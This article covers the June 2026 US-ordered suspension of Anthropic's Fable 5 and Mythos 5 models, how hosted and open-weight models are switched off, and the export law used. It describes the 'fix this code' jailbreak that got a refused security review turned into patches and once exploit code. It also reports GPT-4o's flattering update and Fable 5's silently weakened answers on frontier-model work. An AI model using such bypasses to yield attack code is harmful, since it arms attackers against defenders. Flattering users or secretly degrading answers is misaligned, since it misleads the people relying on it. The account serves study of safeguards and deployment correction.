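# Recalling a deployed AI model and what happens to those who depend on it

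## What a recall is, and the suspension of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June 2026

A recall withdraws an AI model that people already have or use. The term comes from consumer goods, where a manufacturer might ask owners to bring back a car with faulty brakes. People use most AI models over the internet, so a recall usually means that the company running the model stops serving their requests, either on its own judgment or because a government has ordered it to. In the leading case, the US government sent a letter on the evening of 12 June 2026 to Anthropic, the San Francisco company that makes the Claude models. Within hours, Anthropic switched off its two newest models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, for every customer. The public regained access to Fable 5 on 1 July, about 19 days later. Nolan (2026) reports in *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* that this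 was the first time the US government had used export controls to halt access to a commercial AI model already in wide public use.

Four other words describe related steps. A suspension switches a model off but allows for restoring it later. A restriction keeps the model running but limits who may use it, or for what. A withdrawal stops the supply of the model to new users. EU law distinguishes this from a recall, which also reaches those who already have the product. A retirement is the routine removal of an older model from service, which its maker announces in advance.

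The June 2026 case does not fit any one of these categories. The government ordered Anthropic to restrict access by foreign nationals, and Anthropic complied by suspending access for everybody. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), published the same night, uses the word "recalling". Customers could not know then whether it would turn out to be a suspension or a recall. In mid-June, prediction markets put the chance of a return by 1 July at only about 55%, according to the blogger thezvi's *The Once And Future Fable #3*.

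How far these steps can reach depends on who holds the weights, the learned numbers that make up a model. Anyone with a copy of the weights and enough computing power can run the model. A hosted model runs on servers that its maker or a cloud partner controls. As Rozenshtein (2026) explains in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, customers send requests and receive answers through an app or an API (an interface by which one program calls another), and the weights never leave the servers. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are hosted models, which is why one company could end their use in an evening. The maker of an open-weight model publishes the weights for download, so copies end up on machines the maker knows nothing about. Taking down the download page amounts to a withdrawal, but the maker has no access to the copies already downloaded.

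### One model, two sets of safeguards

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on Tuesday 9 June. Both run on the same underlying model but differ in their safeguards and in who may use them.

In April, Anthropic announced the first Mythos model, whose hacking skills it considered too dangerous for the general public. Mythos could find previously unknown flaws in software, including code that human experts had examined for decades, and could combine several flaws into a complete attack without human help. Anthropic gave it to selected organisations under a programme called Project Glasswing so that they could find and patch flaws in their own software before attackers found them. Herrera and Nolan (2026), in *The week that changed AI*, count 12 launch partners, all American, then about 40 more US software companies, and later a list of 111 organisations, many of them overseas, which the administration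 approved. Mythos 5 was the new version for a small number of these partners, and Fable 5 was the version for everyone else.

Safety classifiers were the main barrier between Fable 5's users and the hacking skills. These are smaller automated systems that block requests or answers they rate as dangerous. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Releases Mythos-Like Model Without Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reported on launch day that the blocked subjects included cybersecurity and biology, and that an earlier, less capable model, Claude Opus 4.8, answered instead. Anthropic told reporters that at least 95% of sessions ran entirely on Fable 5's own answers, though Fortune's *Anthropic releases its first Mythos model to the public* (2026) also quoted a company representative conceding that the filters would block some harmless requests at first.

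That over-blocking was deliberate and is central to the later dispute. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes how the company sets the threshold. Some cybersecurity requests are plainly harmful, such as a request to build a chain of exploits (code that takes advantage of flaws). Others are ambiguous, such as a request to search for vulnerabilities, which could come from a defender or an attacker. The classifiers block both kinds, along with some requests that are probably innocent. Anthropic calls this last group a safety margin, meant to ensure that a user who narrowly gets past the filter obtains little of value. Anthropic made this margin much wider for Fable 5 than for any earlier launch.

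Before the launch, Anthropic's own staff, the US government, the UK's AI Security Institute and several private organisations spent thousands of hours trying to break these safeguards. None found a universal jailbreak, a way of prompting that gets past the safeguards across a broad range of harmful tasks. Anthropic said at the time that it expected narrower jailbreaks, since no developer knows how to prevent them all. It planned to keep them narrow or hard to produce and to catch misuse by monitoring, for which it began keeping Fable customers' data for 30 days.

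### "Fix this code"

The jailbreak that led to the models' suspension came from researchers at Amazon, which has invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power. Most of what outsiders know about their report comes from Katie Moussouris, founder of Luta Security and a former member of the US government's Cyber Safety Review Board. Anthropic privately showed her the report and asked for her opinion, and she published it through Luta Security as *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*.

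By her account, the researchers gave Fable 5, Mythos and Opus open-source code with publicly catalogued flaws and new code in which they had planted flaws. They asked for a security review, which Fable 5 declined to do. When they changed the request to "fix this code", Fable 5 produced patches. The researchers then turned the output, in several manual steps, into scripts that tested whether the patches worked.

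An attacker could in principle use the same route. *‘Fix this code’* (Kahn, 2026) points out that the model has to find a flaw to repair it, so someone could submit another organisation's code and compare the repaired version with the original to find the weakness. The attacker would still have to build the attack. In one instance, however, Fable 5 also produced code showing how to exploit the flaw, which Anthropic confirmed at the end of June. Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026) reports, citing people familiar with Amazon's concerns, that these "proofs of concept" were what troubled the company. Security teams routinely write such demonstrations, because a test that a patch holds has to attempt the attack the patch should stop, so defensive and offensive code can be nearly identical.

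Mythos had become notorious for its ability to find several flaws in unfamiliar software and combine them into a working attack without help. Moussouris describes nothing like this.

### From the report to the shutdown

Amazon notified Anthropic of the finding. Accounts differ on how it then reached the top of the US government. According to Herrera and Nolan's reconstruction, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned it on Thursday 11 June during a call with White House officials about something else. They urged him to tell Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, which he did that day, adding that he worried about the hacking abilities of every leading model, not only Anthropic's. The Financial Times, as quoted by thezvi, reported that Jassy spoke with officials on Friday and raised only the broader concern. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) adds that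 at least five other companies called senior officials on Thursday evening and Friday morning. Reports also conflict on whether Amazon had tested the model on its own initiative. One of Politico's sources said the government had asked Amazon for feedback on it.

The two sides give different accounts of Friday 12 June. An official told Axios that the administration spent hours early that day trying to persuade Anthropic to pull the model. A source at Anthropic described an unexpected call at 1 p.m. Eastern Time that gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down because of a "national security threat", which the callers did not explain. In several conversations that followed, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that the bypass was narrow. The models were still running when the deadline passed.

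The letter arrived at 5:21 p.m. In it, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick invoked a 2018 export-control statute to require Anthropic to get a licence before exporting either model to any destination or releasing it to any foreign national, including those inside the United States. He threatened "prompt criminal and civil penalties" for failure to comply. According to Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026), whose reporter saw a copy of the letter, the stated reason was a fear that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern might deploy the models. Anthropic complained that the letter gave no details of the danger.

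Read literally, the order did not restrict American customers. But it took effect immediately, and Anthropic had no reliable way to check a user's nationality in real time. The order also covered Anthropic's own foreign employees. So the company shut off both models for everyone, and by about 10 p.m. users had lost access. Its other models stayed available. The government seems to have intended this outcome. When Amodei told Lutnick by phone that evening that the order meant the model could not stay available, Lutnick replied, "That's the point," according to a Wall Street Journal passage that thezvi reproduces.

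### The officials' case and Anthropic's

The fullest public statement of the government's side came the next day from David Sacks, formerly the White House's AI czar and by then co-chair of the president's council of science advisers. He wrote on X that a trusted partner of both Anthropic and the government had broken through the guardrails separating the consumer model from the unrestricted hacking abilities of Mythos. According to Sacks, the administration asked Amodei to fix the flaw or take the model down, and Amodei declined. Sacks said the government then imposed the export control reluctantly and wanted to lift it as soon as Anthropic had fixed the flaw. Anthropic objected that the flaw was not serious, and Sacks answered that a bypass that lets someone operate a cyberweapon is serious almost by definition (Tom's Hardware, *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken*,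 2026). Others in or near the administration criticized the company's conduct more harshly. *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* (Lawrence, 2026) reported that one senior official accused the company of "recklessness". A source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that a fix or a pause on the Friday would have prevented the whole affair.

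The government's case deserves more credit than many security experts gave it at the time, because of Anthropic's own warnings. The company had said for two months that Mythos-class hacking ability was too dangerous for general release. It then released a model with that ability behind filters, and asked the public to rely on the filters. An official who hears that three ordinary words got past them has reason to wonder what a determined intelligence service might get past them. During the dispute, The Decoder's *The US government may be asking Anthropic the impossible* quoted Amodei's 2023 remark that "a jailbreak could be life or death". thezvi thinks the government was wrong but puts its argument fairly with the analogy of a bear that escapes from its cage and eats two flowers, where the open cage is the problem even though the bear did no harm.

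Anthropic replied that the technique had reached only into the safety margin, the band of probably innocent requests that the classifiers block as a precaution. To support this, the company ran the tasks from Amazon's report on other models. Three less capable models (its own Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7 from the Chinese company Moonshot AI) could identify the same vulnerabilities as Fable 5. All eight models that Anthropic tried on the single exploit demonstration could produce the same exploit, including Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model several generations behind. A company source later told Reuters that the flaws had also been known and patched before the researchers used them.

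Anthropic had an interest in these results and chose the only outsider who reviewed the report. Still, Amazon or the government could repeat the comparison in an afternoon, and Moussouris's reading agrees with it. About a hundred security professionals soon signed an open letter supporting Anthropic, though almost none of them had seen the report. According to a paraphrase Anthropic published on the day the controls were lifted, researchers at the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested the old and new safeguards and found both extraordinarily strong.

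There is good evidence that what Amazon demonstrated was minor, but less evidence about what a more ambitious attacker might have achieved with the same technique. thezvi proposed a test that would settle the question. Someone would use Fable 5, with only the "fix this code" method, to attack real, unpatched software containing a flaw that Mythos had found but weaker models could not find and exploit. The result would then be compared with attempts using GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8. Anthropic asserted in its 30 June post that the technique exposed no ability unique to Mythos, but the comparisons it reported all used the flaws from Amazon's report. The government has publicly offered nothing to support the phrase "cyber weapon".

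Anthropic's second complaint was about procedure. Before the shutdown, it had received only spoken evidence of a narrow jailbreak. It argued that applying the same standard to every company would stop all new model releases, because every model on the market has jailbreaks of this sort. Anthropic did not dispute that a government should be able to block an unsafe model, but it wanted this done through a statutory process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts".

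Both sides agree that officials asked Anthropic to take Fable 5 down and that the company kept it running until the letter came. Whether Anthropic refused to fix the model is disputed by two anonymous sources in Axios' *They screwed us* (2026). A person familiar with the administration's thinking says the company's opening position was that there was no real issue and it would do nothing, while a person close to Anthropic says it never refused to resolve the matter. Both could be honest descriptions of the same phone calls, since a company that sees no fault has nothing to fix. Anthropic could hardly have produced a technical fix within 90 minutes, given that the eventual one took more than two weeks, but it could have taken the model offline. Even thezvi, who calls the jailbreak claim nonsense, thinks Anthropic should have done so at once and argued afterwards.

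Whether the government had cleared the launch beforehand is also disputed. One source close to Anthropic said that the company had given notice of the release several times and that nobody objected. Another told Reuters that the company had received approval. By 15 June, Axios was reporting Anthropic's position as "explicit approval". No document has surfaced to show whether the government approved the release or just didn't object. Administration officials responded that Anthropic had failed to honour an executive order of 2 June. The order set up a voluntary scheme for developers to offer their strongest models to the government for testing for up to 30 days before releasing them to trusted partners. The testing process did not yet exist when Fable 5 came out.

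The government's motive is even less clear. Albergotti (2026), in *White House's export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access*, cited a source who said that officials acted partly on a suspicion that a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos. Anthropic replied that the White House never raised this in the talks about the jailbreak. The story may stem from an incident some weeks earlier, when the government objected to Mythos access for a foreign telecommunications company that it suspected of Chinese ties. The White House says the government threatened export controls; Anthropic says it cut the company off without any such threat. The Washington Post reported that the National Security Agency was already pressing for emergency export controls before Fable 5 went on sale. Earlier in the year, the Pentagon had also blacklisted Anthropic as a "supply chain risk"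 after the company refused to let the military use its models for mass domestic surveillance or autonomous weapons. Sacks denied that this dispute was connected to the export control, but Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth welcomed the control as proof that the Pentagon had been right to throw Anthropic out. The public evidence does not settle whether the jailbreak was the whole reason for the letter or only the occasion for it.

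### The new classifier and the terms of return

Anthropic's senior technical staff were in Washington by Sunday 14 June. The first round of talks ended without a result on Tuesday 16 June. By Thursday 18 June, Politico was reporting that Anthropic and the government were working on a deal that would include developing a joint way to judge future jailbreaks. On 26 June the government let Anthropic restore access to Mythos 5 for a set of US organisations. It lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 became available again worldwide on 1 July.

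For the technical part of the settlement, Anthropic trained a new safety classifier, in consultation with the government, to recognise the behaviour in Amazon's report. The classifier blocks that technique in over 99% of cases, and Opus 4.8 answers the blocked requests instead. In the remaining cases, Anthropic says, the model may give information that is not detailed enough to help an attacker. The classifier also flags programmers' harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging. Anthropic gave no figure for the increase but promised to reduce it over time.

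Moussouris had written in June that nobody could meaningfully fix this behaviour and that any attempt would weaken the model for defenders. She was wrong that it could not be blocked, at least in the form Amazon reported, but apparently right about the effect on defenders. The 99% figure measures success against only one known technique, and the next person to test the model will try a different one.

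Anthropic concluded from the episode that the industry had no agreed way to rate how severe a jailbreak is. Developers could not tell which findings to treat as urgent, and governments had no threshold for acting. Anthropic began working with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other Glasswing partners to draft a scale that scores a jailbreak on four criteria.

| Criterion | Scores low when | Scores high when |
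|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | widely available tools, including weaker models, can already do the same | it significantly speeds up even experts |
| Breadth of capability gain | it works only for narrow targets | one technique works for many targets or kinds of attack |
| Ease of weaponization | it takes skilled prompting and many retries | it works on a single prompt, or on the first or second try |
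| Discoverability | finding it takes specialist knowledge | it is widely known and available online |

The first two criteria describe what an attacker gains, and the last two describe how soon the jailbreak could cause real-world harm. Amazon's finding is hard to rate overall because its scores vary so much. On Anthropic's evidence, it rates very low for capability gain. It must rate near the top for discoverability, since programmers type some version of "fix this code" every day and the press had printed the phrase by 15 June. It falls somewhere in between for ease of weaponization, because it takes one plain prompt followed by several steps of manual work. The June draft has no rule for combining the scores. An official who cares most about how quickly a technique can spread and an engineer who cares most about what it adds to existing tools could therefore agree on all four scores and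 still disagree about whether to pull the model. With the scale, they could at least have identified the source of their disagreement on 12 June.

Anthropic committed to start deploying countermeasures against the worst class of jailbreak, such as one that attackers are already using to devastating effect on power grids or banks, as soon as it has confirmed the severity. It also began setting up a team to watch the main reporting channels around the clock, and opened a programme on HackerOne where outside researchers can submit jailbreaks of Fable 5.

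Anthropic's promises to the government went further. When a new model materially advances the frontier in areas that bear on national security, Anthropic will give designated agencies expanded early access to the model and its safeguards, and have staff available while they test. It will quickly notify officials of significant jailbreaks and patterns of misuse, and show them its threat intelligence reports before publication. It will set aside staff and a significant amount of computing power for joint research. It will also work with the government and its competitors towards a common, voluntary standard of security and testing, though it added that binding rules for all frontier developers should follow. Some of these commitments continued arrangements that were nearly two years old. Anthropic's announcement does not commit it to take a model down whenever the government asks, which was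 the point of conflict on 12 June.

In his letter lifting the controls, Lutnick wrote that Anthropic had agreed to detect and address security risks in the models proactively, to work with the government on protocols for Mythos, Fable and future models, and to report malicious activity, according to *US lifts curbs on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models* (Thomas, Freifeld and Seetharaman, 2026). He reserved the Commerce Department's right to consider imposing the licence requirement again if Anthropic fails to keep its commitments, or "should circumstances change", but did not say what sort of change would count.

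## How a model is switched off

Every request to a hosted model includes the model's identifier, a short name such as "claude-fable-5". The maker's servers look up the name, check that the customer may use the model, and pass the request to machines that have the weights loaded. Once the maker takes the name off the list of available models, requests for it get an error. The weights stay where they were, so the maker can restore access by putting the name back. Anthropic therefore did not have to delete anything or turn off any computers to end the use of Fable 5 on 12 June.

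### The cut-off on 12 June

The government's letter reached Anthropic at 5:21 p.m. Eastern Time, and Fable 5 kept answering for more than four and a half hours. Willison (2026), a programmer who blogs about language models, ran a script that sent the model the word "hi" about once a minute. The last reply came at 9:57 p.m. The next attempt, at 9:59, failed with code 404, the standard web code for "not found". In the error message, Anthropic pointed callers to Opus 4.8 and linked to its public statement.

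Anthropic announced the suspension before it took full effect. Its status notice went up at 8:50 p.m., according to the copy in IsDown's *We've suspended access to Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5* (2026). At 9:01 Willison could still use Fable 5 in the Claude app and in Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, and his script kept getting replies for almost an hour after that. Engineers often apply such a change to their servers in stages, which may explain the gap. A customer who saw the notice therefore had about an hour to save work or change settings, but one who learned of the suspension from an error had no time to do either.

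Many customers buy access through the cloud services of Amazon, Google or Microsoft instead of using Anthropic's own servers, and Anthropic needs the cloud company to switch off a model for them. Amazon, whose researchers had found the jailbreak, therefore had to cut off its own customers. At about 9:26 p.m. its cloud division, AWS, posted a notice that Anthropic had asked it to revoke access to both models "for all users in all regions". IsDown's *Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Access* (2026) preserves the text, and Reuters' *Anthropic Has Asked Us To Revoke Access To Claude Fable 5* reported the request the same day.

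Other companies build products on the model or resell access to it. GitHub added Fable 5 to its Copilot programming assistant on launch day. It suspended the model throughout Copilot on 12 June, according to an editor's note on the launch announcement (GitHub, 2026). Vercel runs a gateway that lets a program reach many companies' models through one connection. It suspended the model for all its users and told them it did not know "if or when" access would return (Vercel, *Claude Fable 5 access suspended on AI Gateway*). A smaller reseller that bought its access through AWS paused sales at 10:25 p.m. Eastern Time, according to APIYI's *claude-fable-5 supply paused* (2026).

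Customers further removed from Anthropic got less informative errors. Willison got a plain message and the name of a replacement. APIYI's customers got code 500, which means an internal fault, with text about an unexpected error and a suggestion to try again. Programs act on these codes automatically, and they commonly wait and retry after a 500 because most such faults pass in seconds. Here the retries could not succeed, and each one made users wait longer. *I Checked Why Claude Fable 5 Was Suspended 4 Days After Launch* (tokenmixai, 2026) advised developers to treat the model as a disabled component and stop calling it until a live test succeeded. The advice is sound engineering, though it comes from someone who works for a gateway vendor.

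Each company that had written the model's name into its product also had to remove that name. GitLab, which hosts software projects, still listed Fable 5 in its chat assistant after the cut-off, and everyone who selected it got an error. GitLab's incident record, *Duo* (2026), describes high error rates across the service until engineers released a version without the model. Even then, users had to pick another model by hand.

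Notice could also come well after the failure. On 13 June, Netlify, a web-hosting company with its own gateway, added a warning to its launch announcement that requests would fail until access returned (Netlify's *Claude Fable 5 now available in AI Gateway* (2026)). Its status notice appeared at 4:25 a.m. Eastern Time, about six and a half hours after Willison's first failed call. According to Pingoru's *AI Gateway* (2026), which logs such notices, Netlify marked the incident as resolved on 15 June, although the model stayed off for another 16 days.

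### Unfinished work, stored data and the weights

Requests can be rerouted to an older model automatically, but on 12 June they mostly were not. When the classifiers block a request, it automatically falls back to an Opus model by default and the user stays in the same conversation, according to Anthropic's support site. For the suspension, Anthropic returned an error through the API and left callers to choose a replacement.

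There are good reasons to tell customers when a model is swapped. Opus 4.8 cost half as much per unit of text as Fable 5 and gave different results, so a business that bills clients or compares outputs has to know which model it used. Some gateways let customers choose replacement models in advance. *Claude Fable 5 access restored on AI Gateway* (Zheng, 2026) describes how a Vercel customer can list several models, which the gateway tries in order.

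The replacement may also do the job worse, or be unavailable itself. A writer for the hardware site ServeTheHome was making solid progress on a development workflow with Fable 5, and found Opus 4.7 and 4.8 much less accurate at it (ServeTheHome's *Anthropic Halts Access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5*). On 16 June, four days into the suspension, about a tenth of requests to Opus 4.8 failed for nearly two hours, according to Anthropic's *Elevated errors across many models* (2026). Anthropic gave no cause. Its other Opus models and its Sonnet models were also affected for the first 37 minutes, so extra traffic from Fable 5's former users is only one possible explanation.

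A shutdown poses more risk to agents than to chats. An agent is a program that calls a model repeatedly to plan a task, use tools and check the results. AWS's *Claude Fable 5* describes the model as able to work on its own on tasks that last several days, so a shutdown could easily interrupt an agent partway through one. The model keeps nothing between calls, so the program stores the history and sends the relevant part with each request. When the next call fails, the agent stops and its files stay as they were. A different model can in principle read the history and carry on. The risk is greatest when half-finished work is harmful. For example, an agent moving records from one database to another could stop with some in each.

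Stored data also outlasts the cut-off, because Anthropic keeps Fable 5 customers' prompts and answers for up to 30 days. GitHub left the model off by default, so Copilot's business customers had to accept this retention before their staff could use it. Under those terms, Anthropic could keep a prompt sent on the afternoon of 12 June until 12 July, well after the model came back. When a maker pulls a model over a suspected jailbreak, stored prompts can help investigators find out who else tried it.

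The weights survived too. Zheng confirms that the model that returned on 1 July was the one customers had used from 9 to 12 June, with changed classifiers around it. To switch a model off permanently, its maker would have to destroy every copy of the weights, including backups and any copies cloud partners held for it. Outsiders would find it hard to check that it had done so.

Anthropic restored the model in its own products first and promised to restore it on the three big cloud platforms as quickly as possible. Engineers at Classmethod, a Japanese cloud consultancy, tried it on Amazon's Bedrock service the same day (*Testing the Resumed "Claude Fable 5" on Amazon Bedrock*, 2026). The model worked through one of Bedrock's two interfaces, but the other returned a 404 error in all five regions they tried, with a message that the model did not exist.

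A planned retirement shuts a model off in the same way but gives customers notice. On 31 July, GitHub (2026) announced in *Upcoming August 2026 model deprecations in GitHub Copilot* that it would drop six models on 1 September. It suggested a replacement for each and let individual subscribers on annual plans keep one of the six. AWS now lists Fable 5 with an end of life no earlier than 9 June 2027 and a closing period of at least six months. Such commitments cover a maker's ordinary product decisions and could not have kept the model running against a government order.

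### Measures short of a shutdown

A maker that controls access to a model has much milder options than switching it off. *Deployment corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023) describes the range. It was written when GPT-4 was the leading model and very little public work dealt with how to intervene after a model's release. The three researchers, from a think tank, the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, adapted methods that cybersecurity teams use during an attack. They wanted options cheap enough for a company to use early, as a precaution.

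| Measure | What the maker does | What users lose |
|---|---|---|
| Limits on users | blocks particular people or groups, or admits only an approved list | the whole model, for those shut out |
| Limits on frequency | caps prompts, automated calls, users or applications | speed and volume |
| Limits on capabilities | filters outputs, shortens the model's working memory, stops customers retraining it, restricts autonomous action | particular abilities |
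| Limits on uses | bans high-stakes applications, offers a narrower version, cuts off tools such as web browsing | particular applications |
| Shutdown | takes the model off the market, cuts the power, destroys it, or bars its return until an independent review | everything |

A company can combine these measures. In one of the paper's invented scenarios, people use agents built on a company's model to run a campaign against a small country's government and to steal trade secrets. The company brings back an hourly cap on prompts for everyone except approved customers such as emergency services and energy firms. In another scenario, attackers get past a model's filters faster than the company can repair them. The company considers keeping approved customers connected, but the attackers could break into those customers' accounts, so it shuts the model down completely.

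O'Brien and colleagues divided the work into four stages. Most of it is preparation, done before anything has gone wrong. The company works out how its model could cause a catastrophe and decides what evidence would trigger which measure. It gives named people the authority to act, and agrees on backup systems with customers whose own services are critical to safety. It also writes the right to restrict access into its contracts. The researchers think some decisions should be automatic because a person would be too slow. Once a user has read instructions for making a new pathogen, for example, withdrawing them achieves nothing. The researchers did not settle how a company should divide authority for other decisions, but asked it to consider sharing that authority. They gave the example of Toyota, where any worker on a production line can pull a cord to stop the line.

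The second stage is monitoring. The company keeps testing the released model, watches its inputs and outputs, takes reports from outsiders, and separates real incidents from false alarms and authorised tests. In the third stage, execution, it alerts officials and other developers, judges how severe the problem is, applies the chosen measure and starts the backups. In the recovery stage, it repairs the model, tests the repair, restores service and looks for the root cause.

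Some of this is now ordinary practice. Fable 5 launched with output filters and a fallback to an older model, both suggested in the 2023 paper. The June settlement also followed the paper's pattern. Mythos 5 returned first to approved US organisations, and Fable 5 returned to everyone with a tighter filter. Other suggestions, such as shortening a model's working memory, are now less practical. Developers have lengthened that memory since 2023, and few customers would now accept a reduction.

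The paper was weakest on who would decide to switch a model off. O'Brien and colleagues expected a company's own security team to spot the danger and tell its executives, who would then inform the government. In June another company made the finding, and the government issued the order while the model's maker still disputed that there was any danger. The researchers had advised companies to set their thresholds for action in advance, but Anthropic and the government had not agreed on any.

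Restrictions that users cannot see also cast doubt on everyone's results, even when they affect few people, because no user can tell a deliberately weakened answer from an ordinary bad one. When Anthropic launched Fable 5, it restricted the model's help with building frontier language models without telling users when the restriction applied. It estimated that this would affect roughly 0.03% of traffic. After criticism, the company told Fortune (2026) that it had made the wrong trade-off, apologised, and said it would make the restriction visible.

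O'Brien and colleagues also worried that companies would grow less willing to pull a model as more products came to depend on it. The withdrawal of Fable 5 in June 2026 was a poor test of this, because the model had been on sale for just over three days and several of the companies that lost it still had the previous model connected. Nobody has yet had to switch off a leading model without warning after businesses had spent a year building on it.

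### Withdrawals by makers

Developers have withdrawn models on their own initiative for a decade, usually because the model's output embarrassed them. In March 2016 Microsoft shut down Tay, a Twitter chatbot, after 16 hours because users had got it to post racist abuse. In November 2022 Meta took down the public demo of Galactica, a model for scientific writing, after three days because it produced convincing but false science. Neither was available long enough for anyone to rely on it.

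In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, then the standard model in ChatGPT. The company finished rolling out the update on 25 April. It made the model flatter users and endorse bad ideas, and people began posting examples within days. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions late on Sunday 27 April as a stopgap, then began restoring the previous version on Monday. OpenAI wrote on 2 May that the full rollback took about 24 hours because it wanted to avoid causing new faults. It also admitted that some expert testers had found the updated model's behaviour slightly off, and that it had released the update anyway because its measurements and small user trials looked good.

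A rollback, which returns users to an earlier version of a model, is the mildest way to withdraw one. After the ChatGPT rollback, users still had a model with the same name, and their conversations kept working. A rollback is possible only when the latest change caused the fault and the maker still has the earlier version ready to run. Anthropic couldn't roll back Fable in June because it had no earlier version.

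A company can withdraw a model from one service while leaving it available elsewhere, as Google did when it removed Gemma from AI Studio, its website for trying out models. On 30 October 2025 Senator Marsha Blackburn complained to Google that Gemma had invented an allegation of sexual misconduct against her, with links to news articles that did not exist. Within days Google took Gemma off the site, explaining that the model was for developers and that the company had never meant the public to ask it factual questions. Developers could still use Gemma through Google's API, and because Gemma is an open-weight model, anyone who had already downloaded it still had it.

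### Why open weights cannot be recalled

An open-weight model is a set of files. Anyone who has copied them can run the model without sending requests to the maker's servers, so the maker cannot switch that copy off by disabling an identifier or returning an error. Whoever has a copy can also remove any filters that came with the model, retrain it, or publish an altered version under a new name. O'Brien and colleagues excluded such models from their framework because restrictions on them would be "largely unenforceable".

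A team of Microsoft researchers published the weights of WizardLM-2 on 15 April 2024 and took them down within about a day. They said they had forgotten to run a required pre-release test of how readily the model produces toxic text. By then people had downloaded the files, and some soon uploaded them again to Hugging Face, the main website for sharing models. The team had released two of the models under the Apache 2.0 licence, which gives everyone who receives a copy an irrevocable right to use and redistribute it. The model therefore stayed in circulation after the official page was deleted, but users lost the most trustworthy source of the files.

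A maker or a government still has some influence over large open models. The biggest need expensive hardware, so many people use them through hosting companies, which can switch off their own copies just as Anthropic did. Sites such as Hugging Face can also take down uploads. These steps make a model harder to get, which may stop casual users. They do little against someone who already has the files and the hardware, including the well-funded attackers a government would worry about most.

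Some customers see open weights as protection. ServeTheHome concluded from the June shutdown that businesses should consider running models on their own hardware for critical work, because nobody else can then cut off their access.

An open-weight model is slow to remove from businesses that have built on it, because they have their own copies. If a government told them to stop using one, each company would have to find all its copies, including altered ones inside products bought from others, then choose a replacement and test everything again.

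## Export control as a power to shut off a model in the United States

Congress had passed no law for shutting off an AI model, so in June 2026 the government used an export control law, the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. The Act lets the Commerce Department restrict exports of "dual-use" items, civilian products that also have military uses. The department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) writes and enforces the rules, known as the Export Administration Regulations. They apply to physical goods, software and "technology", meaning the know-how needed to develop, make or use a product. The rules cover nearly everything in the United States and American products anywhere else, though most of these items can be exported without a licence, according to Latham & Watkins' *What the Remote Access Security Act Means for Export Controls Compliance Programs* (2026).

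An exporter usually consults a public list to find out whether it needs a licence. Each entry describes a kind of item, such as a class of advanced chip, and the exporter checks the entry against the destination. A company also needs a licence for an unlisted item, even an ordinary one, if it knows that the buyer intends to use it for certain purposes, such as building missiles or equipping a hostile country's military intelligence service. If BIS sees such a risk and the company does not, BIS can notify the company by letter. The company then "is informed" and must get a licence before making any export the letter describes.

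An "is informed" letter takes effect at once. BIS does not publish a draft or invite comments first, and it does not normally publish the letter. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) explains that Commerce has used such letters fairly regularly to stop sales of chips and chip-making equipment to particular buyers in China, often as a first step towards a public rule. A chipmaker that receives one loses some customers, whereas the June letter covered two whole products and every foreign person in the world.

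### The terms of the letter

According to HEAL Security's *U.S. Commerce Dept Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic’s Claude Mythos 5* (2026), Lutnick required Anthropic to get a licence before sending either model out of the United States, sending it from one foreign country to another, transferring it within a foreign country, or releasing it to a foreign person inside the United States. Anthropic could apply for licences through BIS's ordinary online portal. The requirement would last until BIS changed or revoked it in another letter.

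Lawyers call a release inside the United States a "deemed export". If a chip company in Texas shows its designs to a visiting engineer, the regulations treat this as an export to the engineer's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residence, because the engineer can carry the knowledge home. Normally the company needs a licence only if it would need one to send the same designs to that country. Lutnick's letter required a licence for every country, so a Canadian engineer at Anthropic's San Francisco office was in the same position as a Russian one.

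Some reports misstated who counts as a foreign person. HEAL Security's article, for instance, includes all "non-citizen Anthropic employees". The definition, in § 772.1 of the regulations, excludes citizens, lawful permanent residents (green-card holders), refugees and people with asylum. Rozenshtein correctly reads it as covering only employees who are neither citizens nor permanent residents. An engineer on a temporary H-1B work visa is a foreign person under export law, even though they live in the country lawfully.

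### Military intelligence and emerging technology

Lutnick cited two provisions as authority for the letter. One is 15 C.F.R. § 744.22, a regulation that grew out of controls BIS introduced in January 2021 with *Expansion of Certain End-Use and End-User Controls*. The current text, *Restrictions on exports, reexports, and transfers (in-country) to certain military-intelligence end uses*, allows BIS to tell a company that it needs a licence for "specific exports" because there is an unacceptable risk of the item reaching military intelligence in Belarus, Burma, Cambodia, China, Russia, Venezuela or a group of embargoed countries that includes Iran and North Korea. Russia's GRU is on BIS's list of military-intelligence users.

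The GRU would certainly want a model that finds and exploits software flaws. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) accepts that the two models' reported hacking abilities give the finding of risk some factual basis, but it finds no precedent for using this regulation to require a licence for every foreign person regardless of country or purpose. According to News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), which carried a Bloomberg report on the letter, Lutnick did not explain why the restrictions were necessary.

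The government could have relied on the word "diversion" in the regulation and argued that sales to Austria risk diversion to Russia, because a Russian officer can open an account from a hotel in Vienna. That risk is real, but it exists for every online service that lets people sign up with an email address. If that risk were enough, the list of countries in § 744.22 would no longer limit anything.

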